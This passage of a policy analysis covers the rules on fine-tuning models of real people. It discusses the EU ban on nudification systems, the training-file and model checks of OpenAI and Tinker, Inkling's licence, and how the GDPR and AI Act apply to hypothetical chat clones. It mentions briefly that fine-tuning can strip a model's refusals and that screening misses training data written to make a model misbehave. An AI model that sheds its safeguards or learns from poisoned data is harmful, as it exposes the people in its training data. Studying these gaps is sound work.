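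The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The legal text, reproduced in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

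The ban covers systems designed to make such images and some others, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) adds that providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they can offer a system in the EU. A Space that undresses people on request seems to clearly violate the ban, but it may be less clear whether Hugging Face or the Space's creator is responsible.

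The ban is harder to apply to an adapter. It refers to an "AI system", and the AI Act's preamble says that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. An adapter is only part of a model, so someone who uploads only the adapter file could argue that they have not offered a system, even if the file's only likely use is to make sexual images of one woman. The Act also generally exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal purposes, so the ban on use may not apply to someone who makes the images at home.

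It is too early to judge how well the ban works. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. The Commission is asking Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing about the spread of such tools, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Those questions could affect the apps most people find first, but probably not the files that hobbyists exchange among themselves.

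### Satire, consent and art

Some models of real people have legitimate uses. Two of the models that users moved to Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media notes that someone might use them to mock or criticise him. Satirists can't be expected to get a politician's permission. Civitai's ban covers every model designed to reproduce a real person, with no exception for satire.

The European ban interferes with satire much less. It covers only realistic intimate or sexual material, so it doesn't apply to a realistic picture of Putin in a clown costume or to an obvious cartoon. Cuatrecasas adds that editing an existing picture doesn't count if the change exposes no more of the body and leaves any sexual activity as it was. The ban would cover a satirist's realistic nude of a politician, which some people will regard as a real loss of free expression. But the picture would humiliate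 the politician just as any other sexual fake would, and the satirist can usually make the point without it.

A more practical problem is verifying consent. An actor may want to license a model of their own face, and an artist may make one for self-portraits. Ghosh and colleagues found three requests from users who said they wanted models of themselves. In a fourth case, after other users questioned the ethics of a request, the requester said that the woman in the pictures was his wife. The site could not check whether this was true, and the woman had no means of objecting.

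Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites should ask for evidence of consent before they host a model of a real person. This would protect licensed likenesses, but small creators would have to prove who they are, and the site would hold more personal data. The evidence would also have to show what the person agreed to. An adult performer who agreed to appear in particular films, for example, has not necessarily agreed to let strangers make new ones. The European ban likewise requires consent to the specific image or alteration.

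A hosting ban also restricts legitimate users less than it might seem. People who want a model of themselves can train one at home and have no need to publish it. Satirists can train one on photographs of a politician, although this takes more effort than downloading a finished model. People who want to make sexual fakes can also train their own, so a hosting ban mainly deters those unwilling to make that effort.

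## What OpenAI and Tinker can check and forbid

A site like Civitai can act only after somebody has made an adapter. A fine-tuning service can act earlier because it receives the data and does the training. It can refuse the data, test the finished model and, if it keeps the weights, switch the model off. OpenAI does all three. Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker, reserves the right to inspect the data but lets customers download many of the finished models. OpenAI is now closing its service to ordinary customers, so people who want to fine-tune a model will more often do it under Tinker's rules or on their own computers.

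### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI shuts down their base models. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, that happens on 14 January 2027. Someone who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of that January will be able to use the fine-tuned model for little more than a week, unless OpenAI agrees to sell them dedicated capacity.

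OpenAI told developers by email that it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers need it. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better, the company wrote, and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The passage Sawers quotes doesn't mention safety or privacy.

Some customers disagreed. One, who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters, wrote in the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieval could not produce a consistent personality. This fits the evidence on chat clones in long conversations. OpenAI's explanation may be right for most businesses but wrong for people who build companions and clones.

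### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI still runs two checks for its remaining customers. The first screens the training file. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer posted the error message, which lists two possible reasons for blocking a file. Either too many examples violate OpenAI's usage policies, or the file is an attempt to make the model produce forbidden outputs. The customer had already run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none of them. A check that differs from the public tool is harder to evade, but honest customers have to guess why their files were rejected.

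The second check comes after training, when OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in the 13 categories listed in its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, including hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. This helps small actors, who seldom test whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals.

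Two of the categories cover "sensitive" and "highly sensitive" data, but the guide describes these only as data that violates OpenAI's policies and gives no test questions or thresholds. None of the 13 categories covers whether the people in the training data agreed to its use, and the tests probably don't detect oversharing either. Goel and co-workers were able to use their fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, which had lost almost all its discretion on PrivacyLens, so OpenAI evidently had not blocked it.

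The tests can also fail harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. A dataset that had once passed later failed with identical settings, and OpenAI released an update to fix the problem. Customers notice and report such false alarms, but harmful models that pass are much harder for outsiders to count.

OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide presented it as an advantage that customers could train on "proprietary or sensitive data" without repeating examples in every request. According to *Fine-Tuning Data Ownership and Retention* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, OpenAI keeps the training data until the customer deletes it. It doesn't share the fine-tuned model with other customers or use it to train other models.

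### Closed models that customers can still fine-tune

Customers can fine-tune other companies' closed models after OpenAI's exit. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent.

Even OpenAI's own models remain available for a while on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Under a schedule that Microsoft (2026) published in February, existing customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 until Microsoft retires the base model, then use the fine-tuned models for another year. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will run on Azure until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI shuts down those on its own platform.

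Microsoft also checks the training data and the finished model. If the training file contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer isn't charged. Microsoft then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. Microsoft's sample error message lists hate, self-harm and violence. Tom's chat log would probably pass because it is mostly friendly, even though it is full of other people's secrets.

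### What Tinker's customers agree to

SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) reports that Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025. Thinking Machines takes the opposite position to OpenAI on sensitive data. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) prohibits customers from uploading legally protected information, including health, financial, and other sensitive data, and anything from or about children under 13 (or a higher age where local law sets one).

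Tom's conversation with Mira produced four training examples. Two are about her cancer and its treatment, and one is about Jonas being broke. On a plain reading, at least three of the four break Tinker's rules, even after a privacy filter has removed every phone number. A doctor could not use the service for patients' letters at all. Large customers can negotiate an agreement that overrides the standard terms, but an individual probably can't.

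Thinking Machines names the customer as the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data and carries most of the legal duties under European law. The company is only a processor, which acts on the customer's instructions. Customers promise that they collected the data lawfully, with whatever notice or consent the law requires, and agree to cover the company's losses if somebody brings a claim over the data. In most cases the company's liability is limited to $100 or one year's fees, whichever is more.

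The terms also rule out rights for third parties, so Mira probably could not use the contract to enforce the ban on health information, even though the ban protects people like her. The same document's description of the data mentions other people only as individuals whose details customers might include "inadvertently", although other people write about half the text in a chat log.

The company has the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers do and upload, by automated or manual review. It can delete content and suspend an account at once. The terms don't indicate how often the company carries out these reviews, and they include no safety test of the finished model.

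Customers also may not impersonate another person, which rules out a bot that poses as a former partner. They may use the service only for "internal business purposes", so a clone made as a hobby might not be permitted.

In return, customers get security that few home computers have. Thinking Machines encrypts the data, requires its staff to use hardware keys to reach the systems that hold it, keeps access logs and tells customers about breaches. It promises not to train its own models on customers' data and to delete personal data when they ask. A hospital would want most of these protections from any supplier, and a small actor gets them by opening an account. But the terms exclude people with sensitive data, who need these protections most.

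| | OpenAI | Tinker |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Presented it as a suitable use | Forbids it |
| Training data | Screens it automatically | May review it but has no duty to |
| Finished model | Tests it in 13 categories | Leaves testing to the customer |
| Weights | Keeps them | Lets customers download those of many open models |
| End of the model | Switches it off with the base model | Customer can keep a copy indefinitely |

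The right to download weights weakens the other controls. Thinking Machines can close Tom's account after he downloads his adapter, but the clone will still work on any machine that can run the base model.

### Inkling

Tinker's customers originally fine-tuned other companies' models. On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines released its own, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and audio. In the announcement, *Inkling* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab concedes that the model is "not the strongest overall model available today" but recommends it as a base for customisation.

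Almost nobody can run Inkling at home. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, the combined memory of 19 top gaming cards. A small actor would train it on Tinker, then run it there or on rented machines elsewhere.

The model card reports that the model occasionally complies with harmful requests framed as role-play. It recommends a separate filter for inputs and outputs, and testing before the model is offered to vulnerable groups. This advice is sound, and particularly relevant to AI companions, which are used for role-play most of the time. But it only helps if small developers read the card and follow it.

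Outsiders can't tell much about whose information is in the base model. In *Inkling*, a blog post published the day after the release, Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in the company's documentation of the training data.

### A free licence and a restrictive policy

Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose. On the same day it published its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which applies to the weights and "any modified version". The company considers the policy binding on everyone who downloads or uses either.

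The policy forbids processing or disclosing other people's private or sensitive information "without authorization", tracking or unmasking them, and impersonating them. It also forbids removing the model's safeguards to do anything else it prohibits.

The policy is more permissive about private data than Tinker's terms are. If everyone in Tom's chats agreed, he could apparently train Inkling on the messages using rented machines, but he still couldn't upload Mira's diagnosis to Tinker. The policy takes precedence where the two documents conflict, but they don't really conflict here, since Tom can obey both by not using Tinker. The policy also doesn't specify whose authorisation counts, so Tom might think his own is enough because Mira sent him the messages.

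The policy bans content that people are meant to mistake for a real person's own statements, with no exception for consent. A clone of Tom that answers his friends without disclosing that it is an AI would seem to break this rule even if Tom consented.

It is doubtful whether the company can attach these restrictions to Apache 2.0, which contains nothing like them. A user objected on Thinking Machines Lab's Hugging Face page that the label wrongly suggests free software. The user proposed that the company either state the extra conditions in a notice file, which the licence provides for, or stop calling the licence Apache 2.0.

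Another user published a full copy of the weights under Apache 2.0 alone. The copy's page, xlr8harder's *Inkling*, says that the original had no separate licence file or notice file, and that the policy is not a condition of using the copy. It leaves open whether people who dealt directly with Thinking Machines made a separate agreement. The copy had only 25 downloads in a month, so its legal argument matters more than its role as a source of the model. NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling* (2026) offers the same model under a third set of terms, NVIDIA's own agreement, and lists Apache 2.0 as additional information.

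The policy may well work as a contract with people who accepted it when they downloaded the weights from Thinking Machines. It is much less clear how it binds someone who got the weights from a copy that never mentioned it as a condition. Even a valid policy is hard to enforce, because the company can't see what people do with the weights on their own or rented machines. The company gives an email address for reporting incidents. If Mira complained about a clone trained on her messages, the company could write to Tom or perhaps sue him, but it could not switch the clone off.

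### What a million words cost

Tinker charges for each token the model trains on, so the price is

cost = words × tokens per word × passes over the data × price per token.

A million English words are about 1.33 million tokens. The table uses the November 2026 prices in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
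| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $0.59 | $1.76 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | $1.50 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | $5.61 | $7.48 | $22.44 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $42.67 | $128.00 |

Price depends mainly on how many weights the model uses for each token. Inkling 2 Small, a newer model, is much cheaper than Inkling partly because it uses 17 billion weights per token instead of 41 billion.

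A chat clone would cost more than the table suggests, because each training example usually repeats some earlier messages. If every message appeared in five examples, three passes with Inkling would cost about $112, plus storage. Almost any hobbyist could still afford that, so cost does little to keep people from training on private archives. The main restraint, if there is one, is the terms and any checks used to enforce them.

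### The privacy cost of monitoring

To enforce its ban on health information, Thinking Machines has to look for it in its customers' data. An automated filter can do this without any employee seeing the messages. But the terms also allow manual review, so a stranger might read about Mira's cancer to decide whether Tom was allowed to upload the messages.

The company's list of subcontractors includes OpenAI, which supplies its moderation tool. The list does not specify which text OpenAI receives. This matters to anyone who picks Tinker to keep private messages away from OpenAI.

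A reviewer can see that Tom's messages mention cancer but can't tell from the data whether Mira agreed to their use, which is the most important question. Screening also doesn't reliably catch data that will make a model misbehave, as Anthropic's researchers showed with examples written to pass it.

Testing the finished model's behaviour, as OpenAI does in its second check, is less intrusive because in principle nobody has to open the training file. A provider could also run an automated version of the true-prefix test, which checks whether a model completes real names and numbers from its training data, and show the results only to the customer. Neither company describes such a test, though it would probably protect bystanders more than another filter for hate and violence.

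A strict ban may also drive away the people who read Tinker's terms and take them seriously. They will train on their therapy notes at home, where nobody tests the model. People who never read the terms will still upload their notes, and may not be caught.

### Two readings of the shift to open weights

On an optimistic reading, OpenAI's withdrawal makes closed models safer, because fewer people will be able to weaken their safeguards by fine-tuning. Every version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that customers fine-tuned through OpenAI is also due to stop working on 14 January 2027, including any trained on the secrets of people who never knew about it. No regulator could disable adapters on home computers in this way. The training files will remain until customers delete them.

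The gain is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI did not offer its strongest models for fine-tuning. A customer noted in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the only remaining options were versions of GPT-4.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and o4-mini for training with rewards.

The pessimistic reading of OpenAI's decision is that people who still want a fine-tuned model will make one where no provider can see, recall or delete it. Sawers points out that the decision doesn't affect LoRA on open models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports growing demand for open weights from organisations that want to train on their own data and run the resulting models on machines they control. There seem to be no public figures on how many of OpenAI's customers have moved to open models and how many have gone back to prompting.

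Some developers and researchers want an option between closed and open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, opening a model further only after it has proved safe. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* treats hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate stage, in which the provider can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access.

On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab announced in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* that customers could fine-tune the new model on Tinker but could not download their trained versions until the company released the weights. It planned to do so the following week, after outside safety tests. Before the release, it could still withdraw any customer's model.

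However, these stages are meant to control dangerous abilities. Before releasing the first Inkling, Thinking Machines had outside organisations test for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons or hacking, and loss of human control. It also fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals, then tested the modified model on weapons and hacking. It lists no test of how readily Inkling memorises a customer's private data.

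Keeping the strongest models closed may delay their misuse for biological weapons or cyberattacks, where a model's strength matters a great deal. Strength matters less for the misuse of private data, since the most convincing clone in Shi and co-workers' experiment was a small model from 2024. Anyone who has already downloaded that model can fine-tune it without asking OpenAI or Thinking Machines, whatever either company decides about its next model.

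## European law and the person working at home

Once Tom has downloaded his adapter, no company can switch it off, so any outside limit on what he does with it must come from the law. The European Union's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights over data about themselves and imposes duties on the controller, the role that Tinker's terms assign to the customer. The AI Act separately regulates AI models and systems. Both laws have exceptions for private individuals that cover much of what a hobbyist does at home.

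### The household exemption

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply to what an individual does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The preamble excludes anything connected to professional or commercial work, and gives letters, address lists and some social networking as examples of exempt activities. If the exemption applies, none of the GDPR does, so the person needs no legal justification under it for using the data, and the people in the data have no GDPR rights against that person. The exemption applies regardless of how sensitive the data is, so it can cover a list of friends' illnesses.

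The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has read the exemption narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a catechist in a Swedish parish, made web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues. The pages gave names, some phone numbers and hobbies, and the news that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. A Swedish court fined Lindqvist 4,000 kronor, and her appeal led to a ruling from the Court of Justice in 2003. The Court held that the exemption does not cover publishing data online to an indefinite number of people. It also treated the foot injury as health data, so even a minor medical detail can qualify. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*, the Court has since confirmed this approach in cases about notes from door-to-door preaching and about sharing a video.

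The other leading case involved František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath. In October 2007 somebody broke a window with a catapult, and the recording helped the police identify two suspects. The Court ruled in 2014 that filming public space, even in part, is not a purely personal activity (Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*). Ryneš therefore had to follow data protection rules, but he had not necessarily broken them, because protecting a home can be a good enough reason to process data.

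In the same judgment, which EU Law Radar reproduces, the Court accepted that letters and address books stay exempt even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. This supports the claim to an exemption for people who train a model on their own archive. Both rulings interpret a 1995 directive whose exemption is nearly the same as the GDPR's. The Court does not seem to have ruled on a fine-tuned model, so applying these cases to one means arguing by analogy.

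### Three people with three models

Suppose three people in the EU each fine-tune a model. Ana uses her own diary, which mentions Mira's cancer, and keeps the model on her laptop. Tom uses a closed group chat of nine friends, including Mira and Jonas, and publishes the adapter on Hugging Face. Jonas's therapist, who works alone, uses session notes to train a model that drafts new ones.

| | Ana's diary | Tom's group chat | The therapist's notes |
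|---|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR apply? | Almost certainly not | Yes, at the latest from publication | Yes |
| Controller | Nobody with duties under the GDPR | Tom | The therapist |
| Legal basis | Not needed | Consent, or possibly legitimate interest | Probably consent |
| Condition for health data | Not needed | Explicit consent | Explicit consent, or possibly health care |
| What Mira can demand | Nothing under the GDPR | Information, a copy of her data, erasure, compensation | Erasure in principle, but she may never hear of the model |
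| Still unsettled | Whether training is a household activity | Whether the exemption covers training before publication | Whether "health care" includes fine-tuning |

### The diary

Keeping a diary is a highly personal activity, even though diaries have always contained other people's secrets. Training a model on a diary goes further than writing one, but it gives nobody outside the home access to anything new. A court would probably treat the training like keeping letters and address books.

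Mira therefore can't use the GDPR to make Ana delete the model or even confirm that it exists. If a burglar takes the laptop, Ana has no duty under the GDPR to report the breach or warn Mira. She might still have a claim against Ana under national privacy law, which the household exemption does not affect, but she would have to know about the model first.

Ana could lose the exemption if she runs a small business and uses the model to answer customers, because the activity is no longer purely personal. Letting her brother try it probably wouldn't affect the exemption, but making it public could, because a bot that anyone can question resembles Lindqvist's web pages. It isn't clear how a court would treat a clone that answers only its owner's friends on Telegram, since its audience is limited but it may tell one friend what another said in confidence.

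The exemption also does not cover companies that provide the means for private processing. If Ana trains on a rented machine, the company that runs it still has duties under the GDPR, such as keeping her data secure, even though she has none.

### The group chat

Tom's case is closer to Lindqvist's because anyone can download his adapter. It makes no difference that he is an amateur and charges nothing. If he meant to publish from the start, the exemption probably never covered the training either. If he trained the model for himself and changed his mind months later, the GDPR may apply only from then on.

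As the controller, Tom needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent would have to come from everyone the chat identifies, including people the group only gossiped about. The alternative is legitimate interest, which involves a balancing test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains how the test applies to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Tom's interest would have to be lawful, clearly stated and real, with no less intrusive way to pursue it. His friends' interests must also not outweigh his own.

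Entertaining strangers with a funny bot may well be a lawful interest, but Tom could do it with invented conversations. He would also struggle with the balancing test. The EDPB tells regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the controller, the setting in which they gave the information and whether it was already public. People who write to eight friends in a closed group don't expect their messages to become training data for a public model.

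Health data needs a further justification. Article 9 bans the processing of special categories of data, including data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but Mira told only the group about her cancer. Her explicit consent is realistically the only exception left.

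One such message can affect the whole archive. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects mixed data in bulk and cannot separate it at the time of collection, the ban covers the entire set if a single item is sensitive and no exception applies. Tom could argue that he can separate his messages, but he would have to find every mention of illness, sex or religion in years of chat, and the usual privacy filters miss mentions written in ordinary words.

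Mira can ask Tom what data he holds about her, where he got it and what he uses it for, and he normally has a month to answer. She can demand erasure, claim compensation for harm and complain to a regulator free of charge. Because Tom made the data public, Article 17(2) requires him to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers who are using it that she wants their copies erased. He has no list of the people who downloaded his adapter, so he can do little more than put a notice on its page.

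People who download the adapter may have duties too. According to the EDPB, a company that uses someone else's model should check whether its maker trained it unlawfully, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. If the adapter is labelled as trained on a group chat, with no mention of consent, the company would find it hard to claim that it saw no problem. A teenager who downloads the same file for private amusement is probably exempt.

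### The therapist's notes

The therapist never had the exemption, even if the notes and the model stay on one encrypted laptop, because the work is professional.

A therapist can normally keep notes without asking for consent, since Article 9 has an exception for health care by professionals bound to secrecy. Training a model is a different use of the notes, and the exception covers it only if it is necessary for care. Therapists have so far provided care without fine-tuned models, so arguing that better notes lead to better care may not be enough. Explicit consent is safer, but it has to be freely given, and a patient who depends on the therapist may not feel able to refuse.

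Patients who agree can change their minds. The therapist must then stop using their data for training and, unless another legal ground applies, erase the training copy. The therapist may still have to keep the original notes, because many countries require health professionals to do so for years.

Jonas's consent doesn't cover Mira, whom he may have discussed for half a session. She has rights over the information about her in the notes, but the therapist may have no duty to inform her, because Article 14(5)(d) removes that duty when the data must stay confidential under professional secrecy. This exception protects Jonas, since telling Mira would reveal that he is in therapy, but it also means she will probably never ask for the erasure she may be entitled to.

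A hospital must appoint a data protection officer and assess the risks in writing before it starts high-risk processing on a large scale. Under the GDPR's preamble, an individual health professional's handling of patient data does not count as "large scale", and a risk assessment should not be mandatory. The therapist must still keep the data secure and report most breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. But the GDPR doesn't require anyone else to look at the plan before training starts, even though the notes may be more sensitive than most hospital records.

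### The same training at a company

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI on data that AI agents extract from people's private emails and chats. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users, and "not compliant with the GDPR". It notes that the other people in a conversation are likely to be unaware that an agent is reading it.

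Someone who trains a clone on the same messages at home exposes the same people without their knowledge, but the exemption probably covers this as long as the clone stays private. One reason to treat companies more strictly is that a company would hold millions of people's messages and might build products from them, while a home user holds messages that friends sent to them. Another is that enforcing the GDPR in people's homes would mean regulators inspecting diaries and family photographs, which would itself be a serious invasion of privacy.

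According to van de Sloot's *Home is where the heart is*, the exemption also rests on legislators' assumption that personal and household activities were unlikely to do much harm. Van de Sloot points to the powerful data technologies that ordinary people can now use. The legislators of 1995 had in mind something like an address book, not a model that can imitate a friend in conversation. But the worst harms from home fine-tuning usually begin when someone publishes the model or uses it to deceive others. Publication already ends the exemption, and deception may break other laws. The people left unprotected are mainly those whose secrets are in a private model that later leaks.

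### When a model counts as personal data

Tom might argue that his adapter contains no personal data, only numbers. If he is right, publishing it discloses nothing about Mira, and she can't ask him to erase anything from it. National regulators had no common position on this question. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for an opinion, which the Board adopted in December 2024.

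The EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It considers a model anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

Regulators should take into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on cost, time, available technology and what other information an attacker may have. The opinion gives no numerical threshold, but its test covers "every person", so a model that reliably protects only eight of the nine friends fails.

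Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about a particular person. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice. The same reasoning should apply to a text clone of a friend or an image adapter of a real woman. A clone of Tom is certainly not anonymous for Tom, but whether it is anonymous for Mira depends on what information about her others can extract from it.

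Publishing the model makes the test harder to pass. A regulator may judge a model that only a few employees can use differently from one that unknown people can attack with unknown methods. Researchers have extracted many phone numbers from small fine-tuned models, so Tom would have trouble showing that the risk to his friends is insignificant.

Tom would also have to document his case. The EDPB wants regulators to look at how the controller selected and cleaned the data, trained the model and tested it. It singles out differential privacy as important, though no single measure is decisive. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. If Tom can't show that his measures worked, the regulator can conclude that he has breached the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance. Few hobbyists could produce this documentation, and many small companies couldn't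 either.

The opinion guides regulators but does not bind the courts, and a judge could still decide that an adapter is not personal data. Treating one's own adapter as personal data is the safer course however a court rules.

### What erasure can mean for weights

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the controller processed it unlawfully. But nobody can identify the weights that hold Mira's diagnosis the way she could identify a row in a database. The EDPB's answer concentrates on the powers of regulators, who can fine the controller, restrict the use of the data, or make the controller erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order the controller to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided this is proportionate.

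Proportionality protects small companies and individuals less than one might expect. Erasing a large developer's main model could destroy work worth many millions, so a regulator would look hard for a milder remedy. Tom can delete his adapter and train a new one without Mira's messages for a few dollars, which makes it difficult for him to argue that deletion is disproportionate.

Other remedies are less certain because details can remain in a model after unlearning. The EDPB lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among measures that can reduce the impact on people, but it does not treat them as equivalent to erasure. The courts have not yet settled whether any such technique would satisfy Article 17.

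Correcting a model is no easier. Barberá and Popa-Fabre observe that rights such as rectification are difficult to guarantee when outputs are probabilistic, because a model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

All of this assumes that Mira knows about the adapter and that a regulator takes up her complaint. The maximum fine for serious breaches is €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, but fines must be proportionate. The preamble allows a reprimand instead if a fine would be a disproportionate burden on an individual. An order to delete the model would probably matter more to Mira than a fine, although it would not remove copies that strangers have already downloaded.

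### The AI Act's exclusion for private users

The AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market or into service, and deployers, who use AI systems. Article 2(10) exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so Ana has no duties under the Act when she chats with her diary model. The therapist uses AI professionally and isn't exempt, although a tool that only drafts notes probably brings few duties.

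The exclusion covers deployers but not providers. Someone who connects an adapter to Telegram has arguably built an AI system and put it into service for their own use, which could make them a provider. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Such transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. On this reading, a WeClone user in the EU would have to make the clone identify itself as an AI, which WeClone's developers only recommend. The wording could cover hobbyists, though legislators probably did not have them in mind.

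Providers of general-purpose models, such as Inkling, must also write technical documentation, give information to developers who build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A small actor who fine-tunes such a model would have these duties too if fine-tuning made them the provider of a new model.

The AI Act does not say when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose a test. An individual can be a provider, and uploading a model to a public site for free can count as placing it on the market, but only in the course of a commercial activity. A purely private hobby project would therefore normally fall outside the rules. For other projects, the Commission considers whether the change significantly alters the model's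 generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

### How far fine-tuning is from the threshold

A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens.

The 6 consists of about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out and apply the adjustments. Inkling uses 41 billion weights for each token, so one pass over a million tokens takes

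6 × 41,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

LoRA needs roughly a third less, because the program doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights.

If the person fine-tuning the model can't find out or estimate how much computing the original training took, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead. This figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The table compares both figures with the million-token run and gives the cost of reaching them at Tinker's November 2026 price for Inkling.

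| Threshold | Compared with one million tokens | Tokens needed | Cost on Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of 10²³ | More than 135,000 times as much | About 136 billion | About $760,000 |
| A third of 10²⁵ | More than 13 million times as much | About 13.6 trillion | About $76 million |

When the original figure is known, the comparison is simpler because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights. A third of the computing therefore means roughly a third of the tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion, or more than 300 billion chat messages at fifteen tokens each. Choosing a smaller model doesn't bring a hobbyist closer to the threshold if its developer trained it on a similar amount of text.

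The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission adds that people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is a reasonable measure of how much more capable a model has become, but a poor measure of the danger to people in the data. A few thousand examples can weaken a model's refusals or make it disclose too much, and an adapter trained in an hour can store a friend's phone number. Lowering the threshold would still do little for Mira, because a provider's duties cover documentation, copyright and summaries of training data. A hobbyist would have a lot of paperwork, and Mira couldn't tell from a summary that mentioned "private chat messages" whether hers were among them.

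### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The changes to the AI Act are now law, but those to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

The AI part became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which introduced the ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its other main effects are later deadlines for high-risk systems and simpler documentation for smaller companies. Neither is likely to matter to someone working at home. Steptoe confirms that the existing duties for general-purpose models continue and are not delayed.

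One change does concern sensitive data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards, and the new regulation extends this to other AI systems and models. If no other data would do, the therapist could conceivably rely on it to check whether a model treats one group of patients worse than another, but it doesn't permit training the model on session notes.

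### What it could still change

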